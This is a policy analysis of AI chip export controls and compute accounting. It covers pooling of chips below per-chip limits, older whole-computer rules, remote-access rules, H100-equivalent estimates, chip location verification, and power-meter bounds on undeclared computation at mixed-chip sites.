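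The case-by-case policy remains in place, but Beijing's import restrictions and Nvidia's decision are currently doing more than the American limits to keep H200s out of China.

### Pooling chips below the limit

If a buyer can't get Device D but can freely buy Devices B and E, it needs a little over eight Device Bs or nearly seven Device Es to match one Device D's peak arithmetic speed. At Ant's hourly prices, these replacements would cost 35% and 38% more, respectively, so a limit on single chips would make the computation more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

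The United States has tried to deal with pooling indirectly. Its first chip rule, from October 2022, combined the 4,800 score with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that had slower links but almost the same arithmetic speed. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with the present categories a and b, which use performance density instead of link speed to discourage pooling. Without a density test, a designer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each well below 4,800, and a buyer could recombine them in a cluster. A 200 mm² chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 8 and so falls into category a, although three of them would be needed to reach 4,800.

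The density thresholds do not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. About ten chips with a TPP of 1,599 would match an H100's peak, and the entry would control none of them. The entry also deliberately excludes large, slow chips because they use more silicon for the same amount of computation.

Those who think pooling seriously weakens the controls can point to H2's fairly small loss of speed and to Ant's estimated saving from lower-specification hardware. Huawei plans to pool chips on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware expects a system of 15,488 Ascend 960 chips to reach 30 exaflops in FP8. Each chip would fall well short of Nvidia's best, but a buyer would train models on the whole system.

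These examples are weaker evidence against the controls than they look. H2 was a speed test. If Ant's figures are right, at least three of its five devices exceed the 4,800 limit, including Device A, the probable source of its saving. So Ling-Plus doesn't show that a developer could have trained it as cheaply on uncontrolled chips. Huawei's system uses no permitted American chips, so it is evidence about Chinese manufacturing more than about where the United States has set its limits.

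The controls also keep some of their effect because using more, weaker chips takes extra power and networking, which peak rates don't measure. Based on the 313 TFLOPS figure, it takes just over three 910Bs to match the dense 16-bit peak of one H200. At the estimated 400 watts each, they would draw about 1,260 watts, against the H200's 700. The same job also needs more connections and more exchanges of data, and each chip does less work between exchanges.

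Software adds a less predictable cost. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that some routines a mixture-of-experts model needs may be missing on one platform or behave differently on another, and recommends working with the hardware makers to standardise them. A company can pay for this software work once and use the result for several models, whereas power and networking costs recur with every run.

Production is probably the strongest limit on pooling, because weaker chips can replace better ones only if there are enough of them. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China. Tom's Hardware attributes the shortage to SMIC's difficulty in expanding production on its most advanced processes. If each frontier-scale cluster needs three times as many chips, a country with limited output can build only a third as many clusters.

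American limits matter now because Chinese-made chips are scarce, and a restricted developer gets less computation for its money. This could change quickly. A large increase in Chinese output would make a per-chip limit much less useful, even if no Chinese chip became faster, and an officer who classifies chips one by one could not detect the change.

### Older rules that rated whole computers

An alternative is to rate the complete machine, which governments tried for decades. Category 4 of the US control list covers computers, and in the 1990s its main measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second. CTP had explicit rules for combining different kinds of processors.

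An exporter began by rating each processor, multiplying its speed by an adjustment for the length of the numbers it handled:

TP = speed × (1/3 + word length / 96)

A 64-bit processor received full credit and a 32-bit one two-thirds. The exporter then ranked the processors from fastest to slowest and added them up, with a discount on every one after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

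For processors that shared memory, C was normally 0.75, so processors rated 600 and 400 had a combined score of 600 + 0.75 × 400 = 900. If only data links connected the processors, C depended on position in the ranking: 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slow links reduced C further.

Unlike TPP, these discounts were meant to measure what a combined machine could usefully do. They look pessimistic for modern training. With fast links, 256 identical chips would score about 130 times as much as one chip, and 1,024 about 360 times as much, so joining four groups of 256 would give only 69% of the sum of their separate scores. In H2, four types of chip used together kept between 77% and 104% of the sum of their separate throughputs, depending on the batch size.

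In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which is simpler:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

R is a processor's peak rate in TFLOPS for numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. A machine with ten vector processors of 2 TFLOPS each and twenty ordinary ones of 1 TFLOPS each has an APP of 0.9 × 20 + 0.3 × 20, or 24. APP does not discount additional processors. It is still used for computers, but it is a poor measure of AI hardware because it ignores arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer, which accelerators mostly use.

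Clustering undermined both measures. An exporter had to rate the computer as sold, but by the late 1990s a buyer could order many ordinary machines, each below the limit, and connect them into a supercomputer with standard network equipment and free software. APP's rules for combining processors mainly covered those that shared memory or were connected by specially designed hardware, so buyers could avoid them by using ordinary networking. Lowering the limit far enough to stop this would have meant requiring export licenses for common office computers. Governments instead raised the limit repeatedly as ordinary processors became faster.

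The first chip rule also brought back a form of whole-system control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China, which the regulations define as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOPS) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The control depends on what the buyer intends to build, so it can cover parts that would be harmless elsewhere. It also avoids the old problem of rating only what is in the shipment. But the exporter has to know about the intended system, and 16-bit figures like H2's don't establish whether a cluster meets the definition. Spreading the machines over a larger space could also keep a system outside the definition.

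### Renting controlled chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could apparently rent them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now maintains that the existing rules had covered such arrangements since 2023, because they restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China wherever the chips went. Many of the companies involved probably did not read the rules that way.

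The new rule requires a licence for covered chips when an exporter knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs authorization, even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

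For this purpose, the United States has gone back to adding up the performance of processors, but without CTP's discounts. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit of twelve million is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40% utilization, that many H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, so a customer who can wait that long could carry out a large training run within the limit.

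Adding up the chips' TPP works well for mixed clusters, and can sometimes work even when specifications are incomplete. H2's largest configuration had 384 Chip As at 182 TFLOPS and 2,048 Chip Bs at between 156 and 312 TFLOPS. Its aggregate TPP would be between 6.2 and 11.3 million if 16 bits gives the highest score. An official could therefore conclude that a data centre renting out the same hardware was below the 12 million limit without knowing what Chip B was. With a few hundred more chips, the range would extend past the limit and the official would need to know more.

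The rule also addresses the tactic that defeated the older computer controls. Separate sites count together if their network makes them work as a single pooled resource, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked sites as including those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". However, two unrelated companies may not fit that description if each hosts half of a training run and one copy of the saved model passes between them.

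The aggregate limit applies to computing power that data centres supply to these companies. It doesn't set a general ceiling on how much computing power a Chinese developer can assemble in its own building from chips that each fall below the limits in 3A090.

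## Keeping count of who has how much compute

Limits on exported or rented compute are hard to judge without knowing how much compute already exists and who controls it. Nobody publishes a full count, so analysts assemble one from sales, customs records, company statements and satellite images of data centres, then convert the chip counts into a common unit.

The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

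### Estimates from sales and customs records

Most makers don't disclose how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using remarks in earnings reports, and then divides each share by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates. The quality of the evidence therefore varies by maker, and Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon ones. Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

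Analysts could check the method against sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed for the period up to October 2025, excluding China. He reported 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation, but he counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

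Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world total had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026. Such totals go out of date quickly because the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its datasets. Counting chips alone would miss part of that growth. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are faster.

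Sales databases can undercount the compute in mixed clusters because they leave out smaller makers. Epoch AI's database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. If a Chinese laboratory combined Huawei's chips with Hygon's or Biren's, only the Huawei chips would appear in the total. The database also counts chips when they are delivered, although some may not be installed in a data centre for months.

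Assigning chips to companies is harder than counting them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, and Epoch AI publishes a separate estimate of how much compute developers use. Adding the two datasets together would count many chips twice, once under the cloud company and once under its customer.

Customs records help show which countries the chips went to, but they rarely identify the chips. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes that the international product codes cover all kinds of processors and computers, so they can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary PCs. A server full of Nvidia chips and one full of AMD chips can therefore look the same in these records. Epoch AI combines customs records with production data and estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States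 and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

The Chinese share doesn't measure how much compute Chinese developers use. Some chips arrive illegally, and Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates their number separately, partly from criminal indictments and press reports. Those estimates cover only chips smuggled into China and leave out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### How many chips China makes

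Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It converts the 2026 figure to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) depends on which chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI's estimate includes 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 older 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Epoch AI appears to take the 950PR's speed from Huawei's roadmap, but the card that Huawei sells is slower. If every 950PR ran at the slower speed, the total would fall by about 80,000 H100e.

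Other estimates are much lower or higher. The think tank IFP calculated that a million exported chips, mostly H200s, would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so this puts Chinese production at about 250,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei alone. Different assumptions about memory may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's figure includes chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and others that use a slower Chinese type. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI thinks it would produce about 1% of Nvidia's output, or 230,000 H100e, which is close to IFP's figure.

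SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's most advanced factories could make enough dies for tens of millions of Ascends a year if they made nothing else. This is compatible with Epoch AI's much lower figure, because a die is of little use without memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is probably wrong, because on Epoch AI's figures a hundredfold increase from 2026 would give Huawei almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

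### Estimates from power and satellite images

Analysts can also count compute one site at a time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems. This method works badly for operators that publish little. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on clusters and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they covered only verified systems.

When an operator publishes nothing, satellite images can show how much cooling equipment a building has. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity can be used to estimate their power draw. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The analysts took blurred fan blades on the cooling towers and, in one case, parked cars as signs that buildings were operating. They estimate that by August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts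 (MW) of power for computing equipment and a computing capacity of 81,000 H100e.

The images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, based partly on which chips were available at the time. The compute estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Four buildings should be running by the end of 2026, with 104,000 H100e on 216 MW, or about 480 per MW. The next building should open in 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, which Epoch AI projects will add 37,000 H100e on 135 MW, or about 270 per MW. An analyst who saw only the cooling equipment and applied the earlier ratio would estimate 65,000 H100e for the new building.

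Estimates of a site's compute are even more uncertain when its chips come from several makers. At the power ratings given earlier, chips drawing 10 MW could be 14,300 H200s or 25,000 Ascend 910Bs. At 16 bits, the H200s would provide 14,300 H100e and the Ascend 910Bs about 7,900. Without knowing the proportions, an analyst could conclude only that a mixture of the two fell somewhere between those figures.

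### Converting a mixed fleet

H100e totals also depend on which feature of the chips the analyst compares. Suppose a company has 1,000 Nvidia H200s, 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs and 1,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs. The table gives the published or derived figure for each chip, with the H100e total for 1,000 chips in brackets. All the arithmetic rates are dense, though this is an assumption for Huawei's chips.

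| Chip | 16-bit peak, TFLOPS | FP8 peak, TFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for reference | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 (1,000) | 1,979 (1,000) | 4.8 (1,433) |
| Ascend 910C | 752 (760) | not supported (0) | 3.2 (955) |
| Ascend 950DT | 486 (491) | 919 (464) | 4.0 (1,194) |
| Fleet total, H100e | 2,251 | 1,464 | 3,582 |

The total by memory bandwidth is nearly two and a half times the total by FP8 speed. The chips' ranking also depends on the measure. The 910C is about 55% faster than the 950DT at 16 bits, but it can't run FP8 and has slower memory.

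Counting the 910Cs as zero is wrong, since they can do useful work in other formats. Epoch AI avoids this by accepting either FP8 or INT8 as an 8-bit rate. If the 910C's INT8 rate is twice its 16-bit rate, 1,000 of them count as 760 H100e, and the fleet's 8-bit total rises to 2,224. A rule in which an official wrote "FP8" but meant "8-bit" would leave out about a third of that total.

The bandwidth column is the least certain. The 950DT's 4 TB/s comes from Huawei's roadmap, and the version on the product page has a third less memory. If that version's bandwidth were also a third lower, the 950DT would rank below the 910C on that measure as well.

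For training, peak arithmetic speed is the better guide, because chips spend most of their time multiplying. The analyst should use the number format in which the developer trains. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that major laboratories now use 8-bit formats for training as well as for running finished models, but 16 bits would suit a developer whose chips mostly lack FP8, such as Ant Group.

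For inference, which means running a finished model, the right measure of a chip depends on the stage. Reading a user's request takes a lot of arithmetic, so peak speed is a fair measure. Writing the reply depends more on memory bandwidth, because each token requires reading the parameters again. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. Regardless of arithmetic speed, the H200 could read all of it at most 69 times a second, the 950DT 57 times and the 910C 46 times.

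Epoch AI recently introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A government concerned about how many agents a country could run would have underestimated the growth if it had tracked only H100 equivalents (H100e).

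### When a site counts as one cluster

A capacity threshold turns these measurements into a legal test. As Ansari summarises it, the revoked US order of 2023 required reports on clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The machines also had to be in one data centre. Reaching 10^20 takes about 101,000 H100s at the dense 16-bit rate, or 50,500 at the 8-bit rate. The order covered integer as well as floating-point operations and referred to a theoretical maximum, so the 8-bit rate seems the more natural reading.

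The order never applied in China, but Horinger shows how the result of such a test can depend on definitions. Epoch AI puts the site at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. At 16 bits it would be about half that, which is below the threshold. The buildings are in separate zones, so the result also depends on whether a "data centre" is a campus, a zone or a building. The two buildings running in the southern zone together reach about 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, but the larger one alone reaches only 0.8 × 10^20.

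Even when everyone agrees on the boundaries, an unknown peak rate can make it impossible to classify a cluster. H2's unnamed Chip B has a 16-bit peak between 156 and 312 TFLOPS, so a cluster of 400,000 would have a capacity between 0.62 × 10^20 and 1.25 × 10^20 FLOPS. An official would need a better figure for the chip to classify that cluster.

The network test causes a different problem for mixed clusters, because the link between two chip types may be the slowest part of the network. Suppose an operator has two groups of chips from different makers, each capable of 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second. They count as one cluster above the threshold if a 200 Gbit/s link connects them, but as two clusters, each below the threshold, if the link runs at 50 Gbit/s.

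The slower link doesn't necessarily stop the groups from training one model. In a pipeline, only the results at the boundary between stages have to cross the link. H2's test model passes on 8,192 numbers for each token, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number. At the 84,500 tokens per second that the 1,024-chip job processed, that averages about 11 Gbit/s in each direction, far below 100 Gbit/s. A cluster near 10^20 operations per second would have much more traffic, but its operator could spread it over many links and argue that none exceeded the limit.

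In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty with a much lower threshold of 16 H100e. It also defines connection more broadly, so chips can count as one cluster because they share a site or work together. With a threshold that low, most uncertainty about the hardware doesn't affect whether a cluster is covered. H2's 1,024 chips had a combined 16-bit peak of roughly 220 to 300 H100e, so the treaty would cover them whatever they were. But inspectors would have to deal with a huge number of small sites, since two or three ordinary AI servers can exceed the threshold.

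The US rule of November 2026 also depends on how sites work together rather than on the speed of the link between them. This suits mixed clusters better, but officials have to find out what the operator does with the machines. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers American items mixed with foreign-made ones, however small the American share. An operator therefore can't exempt its Nvidia chips by combining them with Huawei chips.

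### Checking cloud customers

Cloud companies have some of the best information about mixed fleets. Ansari lists what they already record for billing and maintenance, including the type of chip, the hours each customer used it, the network layout and the power draw. Unlike satellite images, these records distinguish one maker's chips from another's.

A developer that runs its own data centre doesn't appear in any cloud company's records. A customer can also spread its work over several providers to stay below the level at which any of them would notice. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In a mixed fleet, the provider would have to weight the hours by chip type. Measured by 16-bit speed, an hour on an H200 equals about two on a 950DT.

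Since November, the United States has made exporters collect some of this information. A supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to companies in China or the other restricted countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Katten notes that recipients with American headquarters don't need the new licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, but must report monthly. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The two figures would be more informative together, because a site that draws far more power than its declared GPUs need may contain other chips.

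ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute, or how companies get round existing rules, without a system of customer checks. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would go further than the November rule. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access to the hardware if that access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

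### Registries and location checks

A chip registry is useful only if somebody can check that the chips are still where it lists them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, recommends making one body responsible for each chip, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

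GPS isn't good enough for the check. Its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and a smuggler could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative measures how quickly the chip answers a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the procedure. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

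maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. China's Hainan island is about 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules it out. A 30-millisecond reply allows a distance of up to 4,500 km and proves very little, since the chip might be in China or in Malaysia on a slow network.

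A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner. To cheat, they would have to copy the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity to a computer near the landmark. The check is therefore only as secure as the key. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that advanced chips already have the necessary identity feature and that developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100s.

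CSET concludes that timing checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most practical approach, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also thinks the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One limit is that the checks show where a chip is but not who is using it, so a restricted company could use a chip in the right building over the internet.

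Nvidia's position on chip tracking has shifted. In March 2026 an industry association it belongs to called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports them, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits.

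All of this evidence is about Nvidia. A regulator overseeing a mixed cluster would have to find out separately whether AMD's, Google's or Amazon's chips have a suitable key and whether those companies would support the check.

### The Chip Security Act and the chips it would miss

American law did not yet require location tracking for AI chips in early December 2026, but it probably soon will. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

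The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require timing checks. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), let the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits of the buyer's site, and gave it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. This is a good objection, although the text would also allow random visits. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little by December.

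The act's main gap for mixed clusters is in which chips it covers. As introduced, it applied to chips under US export codes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The March text covered them when someone exports or transfers them abroad. A Huawei chip made and kept in China involves no such export or transfer, and Huawei has no reason to install an American tracking mechanism.

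In the fleet of 3,000 chips above, the check could confirm the location of the 1,000 H200s. It would not detect the 2,000 Ascends if the owner then added them at the same site, although they make up 56% of the fleet's 16-bit compute and 60% of its memory bandwidth. A registry built on American export records would also omit the Ascends. To learn about them, officials would need the owner's declaration, a physical inspection, or a mismatch between the site's power use and the listed chips.

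## Checking how much computation was run

An inspector who knows which chips are at a site still has to find out how much computation they did. An operator could declare one training run, with a computation total that fits the model's size and training data, and use the same chips for a second, undeclared run. The site's electricity use, counters on or beside the chips, or the speed at which the chips solve test problems might reveal the extra work. Electricity use is the natural place to start, because meters already exist and inspectors don't need the chipmakers' cooperation.

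### Why energy doesn't convert directly into operations

Large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods. Training the BLOOM language model drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for rough detection of such runs, but points out that climate simulations and other scientific computing can look similar. Nobody has published an estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

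Working out the number of operations is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Overhead is the electricity that a chip and its cooling use whether or not the chip is calculating. The energy per operation varies, so a verifier cannot calculate the number of operations by subtracting the overhead from the meter reading and dividing by a constant. It varies because most of the energy goes into switching tiny circuits on and off, and some operations switch more of them than others. Longer number formats use more circuits. Varied data causes more switching than repetitive data, and fetching numbers from distant memory takes more energy than reusing nearby ones. The energy per switch also rises with the square of the voltage.

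Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an Nvidia A100 by multiplying grids of numbers under 60 combinations of conditions. Changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Changing the data altered it by a factor of 1.88, and changing where the chip fetched the data from altered it by only 4%. Each operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). The researchers couldn't vary the voltage on their machine, but they estimate from the physics that doing so would add another factor of about 1.5. The operator controls all of these conditions, and power meter readings don't show which ones were used.

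A meter also counts the calculations that a chip repeats to save memory, but the legal total leaves them out. A verifier who compared the two figures could mistake the difference for a hidden job. The operator therefore has to declare hardware operations as well as model operations.

### The limit on undeclared work

Instead of a single estimate, Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of undeclared work that a meter reading can't rule out. They assume that the meter is honest and that the declared work really ran, which needs a check of its own. Two things restrict the undeclared work, the energy available for it and the chip's spare capacity:

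energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_min + ΔE / (r_min × C)

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

The bound, β, is the smaller of the two. It is a fraction of C, the number of operations the chip could have performed in the declared number format.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| C | operations possible at the declared format's peak rate during the period | 312 × 10^12 per second at FP16 |
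| h | declared operations divided by C | the operator's choice |
| r_high, r_low | highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_min | lowest energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔE | highest possible overhead energy minus the lowest | 41.2 joules per second |
| γ | peak rate in the format of the undeclared work divided by the peak rate in the declared format | 2 for INT8 against FP16 |

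The energy limit comes from the verifier's uncertainty about how much energy honest work uses. Suppose a declared job could have used anything from 110 to 219 joules. A reading of 219 could come from an honest job, or from one that used 110 joules and left 109 for something else. Dividing the unexplained energy by r_min gives the most operations it could have powered. Uncertainty about overhead raises this maximum slightly.

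The capacity limit exists because a chip can't use the same arithmetic units for two jobs at once. If the declared work takes up 90% of a chip's capacity, only 10% is left for other work, or the equivalent of 20% if that work uses a format that runs twice as fast. A larger declared job makes the energy used by other work easier to hide, but it leaves less capacity for that work.

### Results from the A100

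The bound is highest when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. At that point the energy limit (0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26) and the capacity limit (0.58 × 2) are both 1.16. So in the worst case a meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the undeclared work could be in INT8, which has twice the peak rate of FP16 on this chip. If that work had to be in FP16 too, the bound would be 0.66.

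The worst-case figure of 1.16 may not be achievable, because it assumes the most unfavourable value for every unknown at once. It also uses published peak rates, and falls to 0.91 with the rates the researchers reached in practice. To test how much of the gap could be exploited, they ran a schedule of declared and undeclared work and compared its energy use with that of an honest run. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising energy use enough to look suspicious. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

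The bound is loose for ordinary training. On the A100's figures, the bound is about 0.69 when declared work takes 20% of capacity and 0.80 when it takes 60%, with a peak in between. Most language-model training has a utilization of roughly 20% to 60%. In practice, the spare capacity may be less useful than the formula assumes, since a chip that is waiting for data can't necessarily switch to another job.

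More information lowers the bound a great deal. Each row of this table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound |
|---|---|
| The energy used, and that the declared work ran in FP16 | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from repeating it on similar chips at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That any undeclared work resembles one of two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
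| That the chip was in active use throughout, so its overhead can't have been that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The result in the second row cannot be achieved yet, because the verifier has to know the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. Without that, repeating the work barely helps and the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to establish the clock speed, none of which is ready: the chip could provide a trustworthy record of it, the site could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

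The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is doing. The operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which would be useless for training a model. The researchers therefore also measured part of a real language model running on real text in 8-bit form. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. They don't claim that all useful work uses that much energy. A reliable measurement of the overhead, instead of an assumed range, would lower the final figure to 0.030.

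These percentages can still represent a lot of training. A thousand A100s could perform about 9.8 × 10^24 operations in a year at their FP16 peak. If the single-chip results applied equally to all of them, a bound of 1.16 would allow up to 1.1 × 10^25 undeclared operations, about the EU's higher threshold. Even a bound of 0.059 would allow 5.8 × 10^23. This is only a rough estimate, because Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for a whole site and consider it an open problem. They also took their readings from a sensor inside the GPU. An external meter would include cooling and losses in power conversion, which would make the overhead less certain.

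A power meter is therefore a weak way to confirm that an operator did only what it declared. It is better for catching large discrepancies, such as a supposedly idle hall that draws several megawatts.

### Power readings at a mixed site

No one has measured the bound for a mixed cluster, so we can only infer from the formula how it would behave there. Each type of chip would have its own value for every symbol in the table. At peak 16-bit speed and maximum power, an H200 uses about 0.71 picojoules per operation, while a Huawei Ascend 910B uses about 1.28 if its estimated power draw is right. A verifier who applied one chip's figures to the other would get the wrong answer even without any deception.

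An invented example shows why it matters where the meters are. Suppose a site has two groups of chips with these characteristics:

| | Newer chips | Older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in units of 10^21 operations | 100 | 100 |
| Declared work | 20 | 20 |
| Energy per declared operation, picojoules | 1 to 2 | 3 to 6 |
| Lowest energy per undeclared operation, picojoules | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the overhead is known and all work uses one number format. Each group of chips has its own meter. The newer chips have 20 gigajoules of unexplained energy, and the older chips have 60. Each amount is enough for 40 units of undeclared work, so the site could have done at most 80 units.

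With one meter for the whole site, the verifier knows only the total unexplained energy, 80 gigajoules. In the worst case, this energy went first to the newer chips, which do more with each joule. Their 80 units of spare capacity would use 40 gigajoules, and the other 40 would be enough for about 27 units on the older chips. The limit rises to about 107 units, although the hardware and the declared work are the same.

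If the operator declares only a total of 40 units without saying which chips did the work, the energy reading becomes useless. A correctly declared job could have used anywhere from 40 gigajoules, if it all ran on the newer chips, to 240, if it all ran on the older ones. The difference is more than enough to power all 160 units of spare capacity. A declaration from a mixed site therefore needs a separate figure for each type of chip, even where the law requires only the total.

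An unidentified chip has no measured energy range. If the older chips in the example were unidentified, the verifier would have to ignore their energy use and base the limit on their spare capacity, which would raise that group's limit from 40 units to 80. If the peak rate were also uncertain, the verifier would have to assume the highest possible rate.

Metering each chip type separately should be feasible at many mixed sites, since meters could be placed on individual racks, as long as each rack held only one type. The power used by cooling and power supplies that several racks share would still have to be divided among those racks.

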